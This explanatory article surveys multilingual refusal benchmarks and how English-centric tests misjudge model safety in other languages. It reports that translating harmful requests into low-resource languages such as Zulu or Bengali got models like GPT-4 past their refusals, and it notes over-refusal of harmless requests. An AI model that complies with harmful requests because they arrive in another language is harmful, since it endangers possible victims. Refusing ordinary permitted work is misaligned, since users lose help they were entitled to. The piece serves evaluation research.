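# English-centric refusal benchmarks and the safety of AI models in other languages

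## What does a refusal benchmark measure, and how does English enter it?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud or building a weapon. A refusal benchmark tests that training with a fixed set of harmful requests and a rule for deciding whether a model refused or complied. The result is a percentage that people can compare across models. Most of these benchmarks are in English, but the models work in many other languages. Since 2023, researchers have been putting the same requests to them in Bengali, Korean, Swahili and dozens of other languages to see whether they still refuse. The models often refuse fewer of the requests in these languages, but not always. Researchers still disagree about how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from bad translation or faulty labelling.

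### From prompt to score

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) defines refusal benchmarks as sets of harmful questions to which refusing is the only safe response. Running one is simple enough. A researcher sends each prompt to the model, records the answer and has a judge label it. The judge can be a person, but these days it is usually a second language model, known as a model judge. The share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer is the harmful-compliance rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it roughly as

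(1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, y is the harmful behaviour in question, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

Papers call this number the unsafe rate, the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate. The last two names come from work on deliberate attacks, where the researcher adds a jailbreak wrapper, which is text around the request that makes a model less likely to refuse it. Rates for bare and wrapped requests measure different things, even when they have the same name.

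The prompt sets are often small, so the percentages are coarse. With 200 prompts, a single answer changes the rate by half a percentage point. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports a rate of 0.5% for the model Qwen3.5-27B on 200 English requests, which corresponds to one request.

The result depends heavily on c, the judge. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a set of 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics, counts an answer as compliance whenever it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or includes a warning about ethics. Everything else counts as refusal, including a confused or off-topic reply and an answer that opens with "Sure" but contains nothing useful. Counting confused replies as refusals can matter a good deal in a language the model handles badly, but it hardly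 matters in English, because models rarely misread a plain English request.

Judges also differ from one another. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. A rule that looks for set phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, GPT-4 agreed 90.3% of the time, and Llama-3-70B, with custom instructions, agreed 90.7% of the time. Llama Guard, a model built for safety filtering, missed 60.9% of the answers that the experts had marked as successful jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the phrase-matching judges of earlier work, changing the number of tokens (word fragments) a model generates could shift the rate by up to 30%.

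A refusal score depends on the model, the prompt set and the judge. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen sets of requests for malicious code and concluded that refusal rates from different sets are not comparable. None of the thirteen reported the kind of labeller-agreement statistic the reviewers looked for. They also mention an unpublished test of their own in which coding models nearly always refused to explain a malicious technique but complied more often when asked for a program that used the same technique. The difference ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model.

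A model that refused every message would have a perfect harmful-compliance rate but would be useless. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it often happens because the request resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (2023) is a small hand-written set of prompts for detecting it. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and gets a reply about acts of violence. They argue that harmfulness and refusal need separate labels. A judge that checks only for harm cannot distinguish that reply from a correct answer, since both are harmless.

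### The English sets that others translate

Tests in other languages take much of their material from four English collections. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, holds 520 short instructions. HarmBench has 510 harmful "behaviours", including 200 "standard" ones that have no accompanying document or image. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics, so that testers can measure over-refusal as well as compliance. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, is far larger, with 92,000 labelled examples across 13 risk categories. It includes both direct requests and requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts.

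These sets are related. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the standard HarmBench behaviours on AdvBench and on a 2023 red-teaming competition, and Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and that competition. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 drew wholly or partly on older ones. Translation can spread a quirk in a few hundred English sentences to many more prompts and languages. Neuwinger and colleagues start from the 200 standard HarmBench behaviours and 2,500 WildGuardMix prompts and end with well over a million prompts in up to 60 languages.

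### Language, wording and references

English shapes these sets through their language, their wording and the things they refer to, and changing the language does not change the other two.

Of the 144 safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 are only in English. Just 15 contain no English, and ten of those are in Chinese. The dataset with the most languages covers 106, but its test cases are machine translations from English.

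Some of the missing languages matter more than others for a test of refusal, because models have learned them from very different amounts of text. Researchers therefore sort languages by resource level. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the translated set MultiJail, bases the levels on a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A language is high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Vietnamese is high-resource on this scale and Korean is medium-resource. Bengali is low-resource even though it has 285 million native speakers by the paper's count, so the label is a poor guide to how many people speak a language.

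The wording of prompts can also affect what a benchmark measures. Xie and colleagues point out that every prompt in AdvBench is an imperative, such as "write this" or "explain that". They wrote their own base set the same way, then rephrased it as questions, in slang, with misspellings and so on, because earlier work had found that models may refuse an order but answer the equivalent question, or the reverse. Real requests are more mixed. In *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a Kazakh set concerned with young users, 41.7% of the prompts contain a question mark. The figure is 76.7% for health but 14.2% for family matters, where prompts more often describe a situation or the writer's distress without stating a request.

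Benchmark writers tend to phrase prompts as imperatives, a habit that isn't specific to English. About half of the datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contain natural conversations with a model. But benchmark writers have mostly written in English, and a faithful translation keeps their imperatives.

The references in the prompts are even harder to remove. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues looked for behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit, guided by a summary of the usage policies of four American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI). One of their sample requests concerns Republicans and ballot boxes. MultiJail's English originals come from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and an Anthropic dataset, and Deng and colleagues told their translators to preserve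 the original meaning. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked at MultiJail prompts that had proved unexpectedly hard for models in a particular language. Native speakers identified some of the perfectly translated prompts as specific to a culture or a concept.

Laws and insults vary too. Hate speech that the First Amendment would protect in the United States can be a crime in Germany, a difference Xie and colleagues raise as a problem for any broad category of "illegal activity". Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, mention that "banana" is an insult in South-East Asia for a person of Asian descent who seems to have given up their own culture for a Western one, and that one Chinese vulgarity can be a swear word or praise for talent, depending on the sentence. *ScopeBench* (2026) criticises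 safety benchmarks for applying a single global judgement of harm to every prompt, whatever the user's cultural setting. A single judgement is surely right for some requests, such as one for help with poisoning someone, but it is an assumption for insults, political speech and much of the law.

### Translated, localized and natively written prompts

There are three ways to get a prompt in another language, and a harmless request shows how much they differ. Suppose an English speaker types, "My landlord in Chicago still has my $1,200 deposit. Write him a polite email asking for it back."

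Translating this prompt into Korean leaves Chicago, the dollars and the email unchanged. Even if the Korean is flawless, few people in Korea would have a reason to send it.

A localized prompt, which papers also call transcreated or culturally adapted, keeps the story but changes the setting and local details. In the Korean version of the deposit example, a tenant is still trying to get back a modest deposit, but the flat is in Busan, the sum is in won, and the message goes through a Korean chat app.

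A natively written prompt has no English original. For example, a tenant in Busan might write that her *jeonse* contract ends next month but her landlord says he cannot repay her until a new tenant moves in, and ask what she should do. Under *jeonse*, a tenant hands over a very large lump sum instead of paying monthly rent and gets it back when the contract ends. Adapting the message from Chicago would not produce this one.

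The same goes for harmful requests. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher who translates generic English prompts will never come across a fraud built around *jeonse*. Their benchmark therefore gives each country 25 categories of harm drawn from its own institutions, platforms and laws, plus 25 that all countries share.

Localizing a prompt often changes only part of the scene. Neuwinger and colleagues remove the words that make an English prompt harmful, translate the remaining template, and fill the gaps with groups, organizations or events from the target culture. The translated and localized prompts are easy to compare because they share a template and differ mainly in the details inserted, but the template still comes from English. Natively written prompts are more realistic but harder to compare, because they usually lack a matched counterpart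 in other languages, as Zhang and colleagues note of one mixed collection. If a model complies with more native prompts than English ones, the reason may be that the native prompts are harder.

Most prompts of all three kinds also use only one language each. Many bilingual speakers, however, mix two languages in one utterance, which linguists call code-switching. Yong and colleagues want safety tests to include it.

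### How much of the research stops at English

The survey by Yong and colleagues is the most careful attempt to count the languages studied in safety research. They collected papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety" from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language technology. They annotated nearly 300 by hand, dropped the 28% that were not about the safety of language models, and sorted the rest into English only, one other language, or several languages. If a paper did not name its language, they checked the data it had used. To measure agreement, four pairs of annotators were each given 20 papers, which both members of the pair labelled. Agreement was high, averaging between 0.80 and 0.96 depending on the item.

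English-only papers outnumbered the others throughout, by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Other languages mostly appeared in large multilingual evaluations, which left little room for anything specific to their speakers. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about thirty languages.

The word "English" does not appear in 50.6% of the English-only papers. Every paper on another language, or on several, names the languages it studied.

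Yong and colleagues acknowledge most of their survey's limits. It would have missed any paper on toxic language whose abstract never uses the word "safe", and any paper outside ACL. Leaving out other venues probably makes the field look more multilingual than it is, since they chose ACL because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences. A later review with a broader search, *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), also found that English dominates. It classed 189 of 207 studies as English-only or English-dominant, a looser category, and found 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. The review searched only for publications in English, so that share may not be typical of the whole literature.

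Developers' own documents are not much better at covering safety in multiple languages. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models that came with a technical report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

### From an English score to a claim about everyone

A paper that never mentions English leaves its readers to assume that the results hold for the model in general. They might conclude that a model is safe for everyone who uses it because it refused 99% of the harmful requests in an English benchmark. People outside research may make the same inference. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) observes that the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST and China's rules for generative AI have all raised the demand for measurable evidence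 of safety, though none prescribes a particular benchmark. Buyers and regulators who rely on a score need it to reflect the kind of safety they have in mind.

Refusal rates on an English benchmark are evidence of safety in other languages only if three conditions hold. First, the model must treat a request in Swahili as it treats the same request in English, which translated prompts can test. Second, the benchmark's requests must resemble, in wording and subject, the harmful requests that people elsewhere actually make. Translation cannot test this, because a model might refuse every American request translated into Korean and still help with fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean lease with a large deposit in place of monthly rent. Third, the model must remain useful, since a model that refused every Bengali message would pass any test of harmful compliance.

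Checking the inference requires a translation that preserves what made the request harmful and a judge that labels Swahili answers as accurately as English ones. Otherwise, a gap between the two rates may come from measurement error. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point, arguing that the usual success rate alone cannot distinguish a weak model from a hard prompt, a difficult language or a bad translation.

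Which rate of harmful answers matters depends on who is at risk. For a Bengali speaker who writes in Bengali, it is the rate in Bengali. For the possible victims of a fraud or an attack, it is the highest rate in any language, because someone who means harm can choose the language and then machine-translate the answer. An average over languages gives neither rate. Yong and colleagues cite Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, whose harmlessness score averaged 69.3 out of 100 across ten languages but was 18.4 in Bengali.

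## What did the first translation experiments find?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model worked well in languages with little text online. On a multiple-choice exam machine-translated from English, it scored 78.5% in Swahili, compared with 85.5% in English. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report, quoted in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), that it had designed and tested most of its safeguards "primarily in English and with a US-centric point of view".

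That autumn, three research groups independently tested whether GPT-4 and other chatbots would refuse the same harmful requests in other languages. All three found more harmful answers outside English, but the amounts they reported varied widely. For the same version of GPT-4, one group reported 79% for low-resource languages and another reported 10%. The two groups tested different languages and counted harmful answers differently.

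### Five prompts in English, 411 in four other languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 English instructions in AdvBench into twelve languages, then sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or proposed at least one step towards it. They counted it as a refusal if GPT-4 declined or replied that it did not understand the language. They marked everything else, including gibberish and misreadings, as unclear.

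GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of the 520 English prompts (0.96%). The researchers translated the same prompts into four low-resource languages, and GPT-4 complied with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, an average of 35%. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of prompts (411 of 520) that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the four languages.

The 79% figure therefore reflects four attempts per request, while the English 0.96% reflects one. Yong, Menghini and Bach scored two other groups of four languages in the same way, which allows a fairer comparison. GPT-4 complied in at least one language with 11% of the requests in the high-resource group (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) and with 22% in the middle group (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew). The gap between 11% and 79% is still very large. But translation did not increase compliance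 in every language, since GPT-4 complied with three prompts in Italian, fewer than in English.

The researchers also compared the 79% with the results of four known jailbreak wrappers. The most effective wrapper got harmful answers to 56% of the English prompts, again with one attempt at each, and translating the prompts into Zulu without a wrapper worked almost as often.

Hmong and Guarani have the lowest rates of harmful answers among the four low-resource languages, but GPT-4 was not more careful in them. About two-thirds of its answers in each were unclear. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English. It refused only 5% of the Hmong requests. Of the Hmong answers that were clearly either harmful or refusals, 86% were harmful, compared with 76% in Zulu. Yong, Menghini and Bach did not investigate whether bad translations or GPT-4's limited ability in the languages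 had caused the unclear answers. They suggested repeating the test with human translations or prompts from native speakers.

### How harmful were the answers?

An answer needs to offer only one step towards a harmful goal to count towards the 53%, which is a low bar. One example from Yong, Menghini and Bach is a request for a tool to get around government censorship and surveillance. GPT-4 replied in Zulu that a VPN, a common type of privacy software, does this. That answer counts, but many people would see no harm in it.

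Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found the answers "generally vacuous or incoherent". The 2023 paper had printed the opening of an answer that appeared to give instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues read GPT-4's answers in full, they found no usable information about explosives. They also point out that AdvBench is repetitive, with 24 of its 520 prompts asking for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness in a model can be counted many times.

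This is a good reason not to read 43% as the share of requests for which Scots Gaelic gave an attacker real help. But it does not explain the drop in refusals, because an empty answer is still not a refusal. By the original labels, GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests in English and 45% in Scots Gaelic. Yong, Menghini and Bach had noticed that the best wrapper drew more detailed answers in English than translation did in low-resource languages, and they suspected this was because GPT-4 writes better in English.

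### A smaller set with human translators

GPT-4 may have failed to recognise some requests because machine translation had garbled them. Deng and colleagues used human translators for MultiJail, but first ran a pilot with Google Translate. They translated 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages, ten at each resource level. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave unsafe answers about 11% of the time in the high-resource languages and 55% in the low-resource ones.

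Fifteen prompts are too few to show much about any one language, so the researchers added 300 more from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a collection of conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave. They sampled from the harmful conversations and kept only the first sentence of each. Native speakers translated the 315 prompts into nine languages. Other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. With the English originals, the set has 3,150 prompts.

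Deng and colleagues sent all of them to ChatGPT and to the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 that the other group had tested. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

In the pilot, the researchers had compared GPT-4's labels with those of human labellers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, so 0.86 is high. But it comes from ChatGPT's answers to just 15 prompts in the 30 languages. The human labellers, like GPT-4, read the English translations, so the comparison could not reveal anything that Google Translate had lost or distorted.

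The table gives the share of the 315 prompts that received an unsafe answer in each language.

| Language | Resource level in MultiJail | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | reference | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Chinese | high | 2.22% | 3.49% |
| Italian | high | 2.86% | 2.54% |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.94% | 4.76% |
| Arabic | medium | 6.03% | 3.49% |
| Korean | medium | 9.84% | 3.81% |
| Thai | medium | 18.10% | 5.08% |
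| Bengali | low | 28.25% | 12.70% |
| Swahili | low | 7.94% | 6.35% |
| Javanese | low | 8.57% | 11.43% |

GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to an average of 5.96% of prompts in the nine other languages, about six times its English rate. ChatGPT's average was 10.19%, about sixteen times its English rate. These ratios are sensitive to small changes because the English rates come from so few unsafe answers, three out of 315 for GPT-4 (0.95%) and two for ChatGPT (0.63%). One more unsafe English answer from GPT-4 would have cut its ratio to under five. If the 315 prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, three unsafe answers would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.8%. GPT-4's rate in Bengali, with 40 unsafe answers, is well above that range, but its rate in Italian, with eight, is within it, so the difference between Italian and English could be chance.

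GPT-4's average rate of harmful responses was 3.60% in high-resource languages, 4.13% in medium-resource languages and 10.16% in low-resource languages. ChatGPT's rates were 4.34%, 11.32% and 14.92%. Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to come across harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages.

The individual languages fit this pattern less neatly. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers at the same rate in Swahili as in Vietnamese, and at more than twice that rate in Thai. ChatGPT's low-resource average depends heavily on Bengali. Without Bengali, it would be 8.3%, lower than the medium-resource average, while GPT-4's would be 8.9%, still the highest of its three averages. Results also varied by topic, with ChatGPT unusually likely to give unsafe answers about weapons in Bengali and about drugs in Thai.

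Bengali also appears in the AdvBench experiment, where GPT-4's rate was 13.3%, very close to MultiJail's 12.7% even though the two groups used different prompts, translation methods and judges. The English rates were also nearly identical, at 0.96% and 0.95%. But Yong, Menghini and Bach classed Bengali as mid-resource, based on the amount of labelled and unlabelled data available to researchers, while Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource, based on its share of Common Crawl. The two groups' low-resource averages for GPT-4 therefore cover different languages, with 35% for Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in the first study and 10% for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in the second.

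Deng and colleagues ran two checks on the ChatGPT results. Replacing the human translations with machine translations raised the non-English average only slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. Making the model's word selection more random, over three runs, raised it to 11.44% and did not change the order of the resource levels. Neither check rules out bad translations of particular prompts, and Zhang and colleagues later found severe translation errors in the set.

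All these results are for bare requests. Deng and colleagues call this condition "unintentional" because an ordinary user might send such a prompt without trying to defeat any safeguard. In their "intentional" condition, they added a jailbreak wrapper, and the trend across resource levels flattened, with ChatGPT's rate between 79% and 82% at every level.

### One language, or whichever works

Deng and colleagues also scored MultiJail by the any-language rule, which counts a prompt as answered if a model gave an unsafe answer in at least one language. Scoring the same answers this way raises GPT-4's figure for the three low-resource languages from 10.16% to 22.86%.

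GPT-4 gave 40 unsafe answers in Bengali, 20 in Swahili and 36 in Javanese. That is 96 out of 945 prompts, an average of 10.16%. The any-language rate, meaning the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one of the three languages, depends on how many of the same requests succeeded in more than one language. If every request that succeeded in Swahili or Javanese had also succeeded in Bengali, the rate would be 40 out of 315, or 12.7%. If no request had succeeded in more than one language, it would be 96 out of 315, or 30.5%.

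Suppose instead that the failures were independent, so that an unsafe answer in Bengali said nothing about the chances of one in Swahili. The probability of at least one unsafe answer in three tries would then be about

1 − (1 − 0.1016)³ ≈ 0.275

or 87 prompts. The actual number was 72, so the failures overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict. Even so, at least 48 of the 72 requests got an unsafe answer in only one of the three languages. Trying the six other languages as well brought the total to 86 prompts, or 27.30%. For ChatGPT, the any-language rate was 35.24% with the three low-resource languages and 44.76% with all nine.

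For someone who writes only in Javanese, the relevant figure is GPT-4's 11.43% in that language. The any-language rate applies to a determined attacker who tries every language on the list and can recognise a useful answer after machine translation. It can be much higher than the rate in the worst single language; here the any-language rate is 22.86% and the worst single-language rate is 12.70%. If many of the answers contain as little useful information as the Scots Gaelic ones that Souly and colleagues read, the any-language rate overstates what the attacker gains.

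An any-language rate can also rise, but never fall, as testers add languages. The 79% from AdvBench is based on four languages and the 22.86% from MultiJail on three, so the two rates would not be directly comparable even if the prompts were the same. Anyone quoting such a rate should include the number of languages.

### Prompts that began in Chinese

The third group, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), built XSafety, a larger set drawn from different sources, and described it in *All Languages Matter*. It has 200 prompts for each of 14 types of harm, 2,800 in all, and every prompt appears in ten widely spoken languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. Thirteen of the types come from a Chinese safety benchmark, and the other, on physical safety, was originally in English. The researchers removed prompts tied to Chinese culture, ran the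 rest through Google Translate and paid professional translators to correct them. The translators changed 15.5% of the text in a first round and 3.4% in a second. They also adapted wording that would not have seemed harmful in the target culture.

Wang and colleagues avoided the popular OpenAI and Anthropic prompts because the models might already have been trained on them. All of MultiJail's prompts come from those two sources. If GPT-4's safety training had included some of them in English, its count of three English failures would understate how often it fails on unfamiliar English requests and exaggerate the gap between English and other languages.

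XSafety tests more than refusal. Some of its prompts need a careful answer, such as a message from a person who feels that life has no meaning. Six of the 14 types contain prompts designed to manipulate the model, for example by assigning it a role. The physical-safety type consists of multiple-choice questions about which action is dangerous, so a model can fail for lack of knowledge. Outside English, ChatGPT was least safe on this type. The rates are therefore best read as shares of unsafe answers of any kind, not just failures to refuse.

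The researchers tested ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2, Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat and the open chatbot Vicuna, and all four had their lowest unsafe rate in English. ChatGPT's rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the nine other languages, with a high of 37.4% in Bengali. PaLM-2's rate was 10.3% in English and averaged 18.7% in the others. The same figures were 14.6% and 23.6% for LLaMA-2-Chat, which supported only seven of the other languages, and 6.0% and 33.4% for Vicuna. Wang and colleagues later ran a small test on two newer models, Claude 3 and Gemini, with four languages and four types of harm, and English was again the safest.

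ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 8.1% in Chinese and 1.0% in English. Garbled prompts are unlikely to explain this gap, because for 13 of the 14 types the Chinese prompts are the originals and the English ones are translations. Chinese was also a small part of the training text for models of the time (0.13% for LLaMA-2, for example), although there is plenty of it on the web.

English scores did not reliably predict which model was safer in other languages. Vicuna looked safer than LLaMA-2-Chat in English but was less safe on average in other languages. ChatGPT's lead over PaLM-2 shrank from 9.3 percentage points in English to 2.8 in other languages. A language's resource level did not predict its safety ranking well either. PaLM-2's highest rate of unsafe responses was in Japanese, which MultiJail's scale classes as high-resource, rather than in Bengali.

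Some of the gap XSafety found between English and other languages comes from its automatic judge. Wang and colleagues had the answers translated into English and asked ChatGPT whether each one was safe. They then had two people label 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat, covering five types of harm and eight languages. For ChatGPT's answers, the automatic judge put the unsafe rate at 2.0% in English and an average of 10.4% in the other languages, a gap of 8.4 points. The human labels gave 2.3% and 8.5%, a gap of 6.2 points. For LLaMA-2-Chat, the gap was about 15 points by either method. The choice of judge could make a much larger difference. When the researchers tried Claude 3 and Gemini as judges of ChatGPT's answers, the two models marked 85.1% and 44.8% of them unsafe, compared with 7.7% by the human labels.

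Vicuna's results differed greatly between two benchmarks. On XSafety, its unsafe rate was 6.0% in English and 81.6% in Bengali. When Deng and colleagues ran a version of Vicuna on MultiJail, the unsafe rate was 57.1% in English, its highest in any language, and 23.5% in Bengali. The two tests used different prompts and possibly different versions of Vicuna.

The labels probably also contributed to the difference. Deng and colleagues' judge could mark an answer invalid, and it did so for 74.6% of Vicuna's Bengali answers. XSafety's judge had only "safe" and "unsafe", so it had to label any incoherent answers one or the other. Both sets of results show that Vicuna was a bad choice for a Bengali speaker, but they differ on whether it was dangerous or mostly incomprehensible.

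Vicuna's high English rate on MultiJail may reflect its lack of dedicated safety training, but English was also not always the safest language in a test of about 40 models a year later. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) tested these models on M-ALERT, a set of 75,000 prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and found that they were often safe in one language and unsafe in another.

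## Do recent models still give more harmful answers outside English?

Usually they do, but the size of the difference varies widely. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that studies consistently find models less safe in languages with little text online. That evidence still includes the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach measured on GPT-4 in 2023. In tests published since late 2025, the difference between English and other languages ranges from almost nothing for two open models to about 55 percentage points for one Google model. Many of the models in these tests were one or two years old by the end of 2026.

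### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Fernando Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data to AI developers (Welo Data, 2026). In November 2025, the company announced the results of an earlier report with almost the same title and named another employee, David Harper, as lead author (Welo Data, 2025). Both reports cover ten models and 79 languages, so they are probably two analyses of the same answers. Welo Data stands to gain from a large gap between English and other languages, because it sells training data and advises developers to train on data from native speakers.

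For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data took English prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, MultiJail and two other sets, translated them with commercial systems and had people check some of the translations. It gave the same prompts in every language to ten models, which it does not name, and collected more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 for each model in each language. Some of the prompts were harmless or merely controversial. An automated grader labelled the answers. The company says the grader agreed closely with human experts but gives no figure.

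A plain harmful-compliance rate in Yoruba, say, mixes two kinds of failure. Some of the requests would have got a harmful answer in English too, so translation made no difference to them. Migone therefore looks only at the prompts that a model answered safely in English, and measures what share of them get an unsafe answer once translated. For a language L, this bypass rate is

b(L) = (prompts safe in English but unsafe in L) / (prompts safe in English)

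Suppose a model receives 100 prompts in English and then the same 100 in translation, with these invented results:

| | Unsafe after translation | Safe after translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The bypass rate is 24 out of 80, or 30%. This excludes the 20 prompts in the second row, because the model had already failed them in English. The plain rate after translation is 36%, which is 16 points higher than the 20% rate in English.

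The gap is much smaller than the bypass rate because it subtracts the eight prompts whose answers became safe in translation, which the bypass rate ignores. The bypass rate can therefore be high even for a model that is just as unsafe in English. If a model gave unsafe answers to 20 prompts in each language, but to a different 20, the gap would be zero and the bypass rate would be 25%. Chance can also raise the bypass rate. Model output is usually partly random, so sending the English prompts a second time would also turn some safe answers into unsafe ones.

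Across the ten models, Migone found mean bypass rates from 21.9% to 44.4%, so translation undid at least a fifth of each model's safe answers on average. This does not mean the models were 22 to 44 percentage points less safe outside English. In its 2025 article, Welo Data reports that unsafe rates rose by up to 25 points. The rise was under 6 points for some models, which had high unsafe rates in every language, including English. If the two analyses share their data, even those models had mean bypass rates of at least 21.9%.

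The unsafe rate rises more steeply on some topics than it does on average. Hate and discrimination was one of the two topics on which the models were safest in English, but according to Welo Data, its unsafe rate rose from under 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages.

### Which languages and which models do worst

Welo Data found that models failed most in two language families, Niger-Congo (which includes Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Zulu) and Nilo-Saharan (a smaller group spoken mainly in central and eastern Africa). The pattern was broadly similar across the ten models. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in these languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the rates themselves differ by less. For example, if the rate in the Indo-European languages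 were 30%, it would be about 41% to 45% in the other two families. The company found no meaningful effect from a language's usual word order.

Welo Data summed up its 2025 findings as "The gap is systematic, not incidental." Migone's paper is more cautious, acknowledging that its ranking of language families is confounded with degenerate translations, meaning broken output such as one repeated phrase. Translation systems tend to be worst in the languages with the least text, which are also the ones models have trained on least. If a family has many broken translations and many unsafe answers, the ranking alone cannot show whether the translation system or the model caused the unsafe answers.

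The differences between models are more informative. All ten received the same translations, errors included, so the prompts alone cannot explain why one model does badly in a family where another does well. Migone found that the models differed significantly in how their failures were spread over the families, and this result held under every control in the paper.

Migone's last result is a reason not to use such a study to choose the safest model for, say, a health service in Nigeria. The paper calculates the bypass rate in three ways, which differ only in how they condition on safe English answers. All three estimate the same quantity from the same answers, yet nine of the ten models change rank depending on the method.

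For example, suppose two hypothetical models each receive 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones. Model A answers all 100 safely in English, while model B answers only the easy ones safely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts that became unsafe in translation | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Hard prompts that became unsafe in translation | 30 of 50 | none count, because all were unsafe in English |
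| Bypass rate on the prompts each model answered safely in English | 40% | 30% |
| Bypass rate on the prompts both models answered safely in English | 20% | 30% |

Model B looks better by the first method because that method leaves out the hard prompts model B failed in English. Model A is better on the prompts that both models handled in English. Neither method is wrong, but a reader who saw only one result would feel sure which model to buy and might be mistaken.

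### A laptop test of Llama

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a much smaller check that anyone with a good laptop could repeat in about two hours. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 100 HarmBench behaviours in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An open translation model translated the prompts from English, and a small version of Llama Guard labelled the answers.

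Gaikwad left out the 25 prompts about copyright because they turned out to measure ability rather than safety. Llama reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the remaining 75 prompts, it gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog, seven each in Hindi and Yoruba, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Outside English, 35 of its 375 answers were unsafe, or 9.3%.

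If the true rates were equal, the probability of a result this lopsided would be 0.0013, according to a statistical test. But the test treats the 375 answers as independent, and they come from the same 75 prompts in five languages. A prompt that fails in Hindi may be more likely to fail in Bengali, which would make the evidence weaker than the figure implies. Zero out of 75 in English is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

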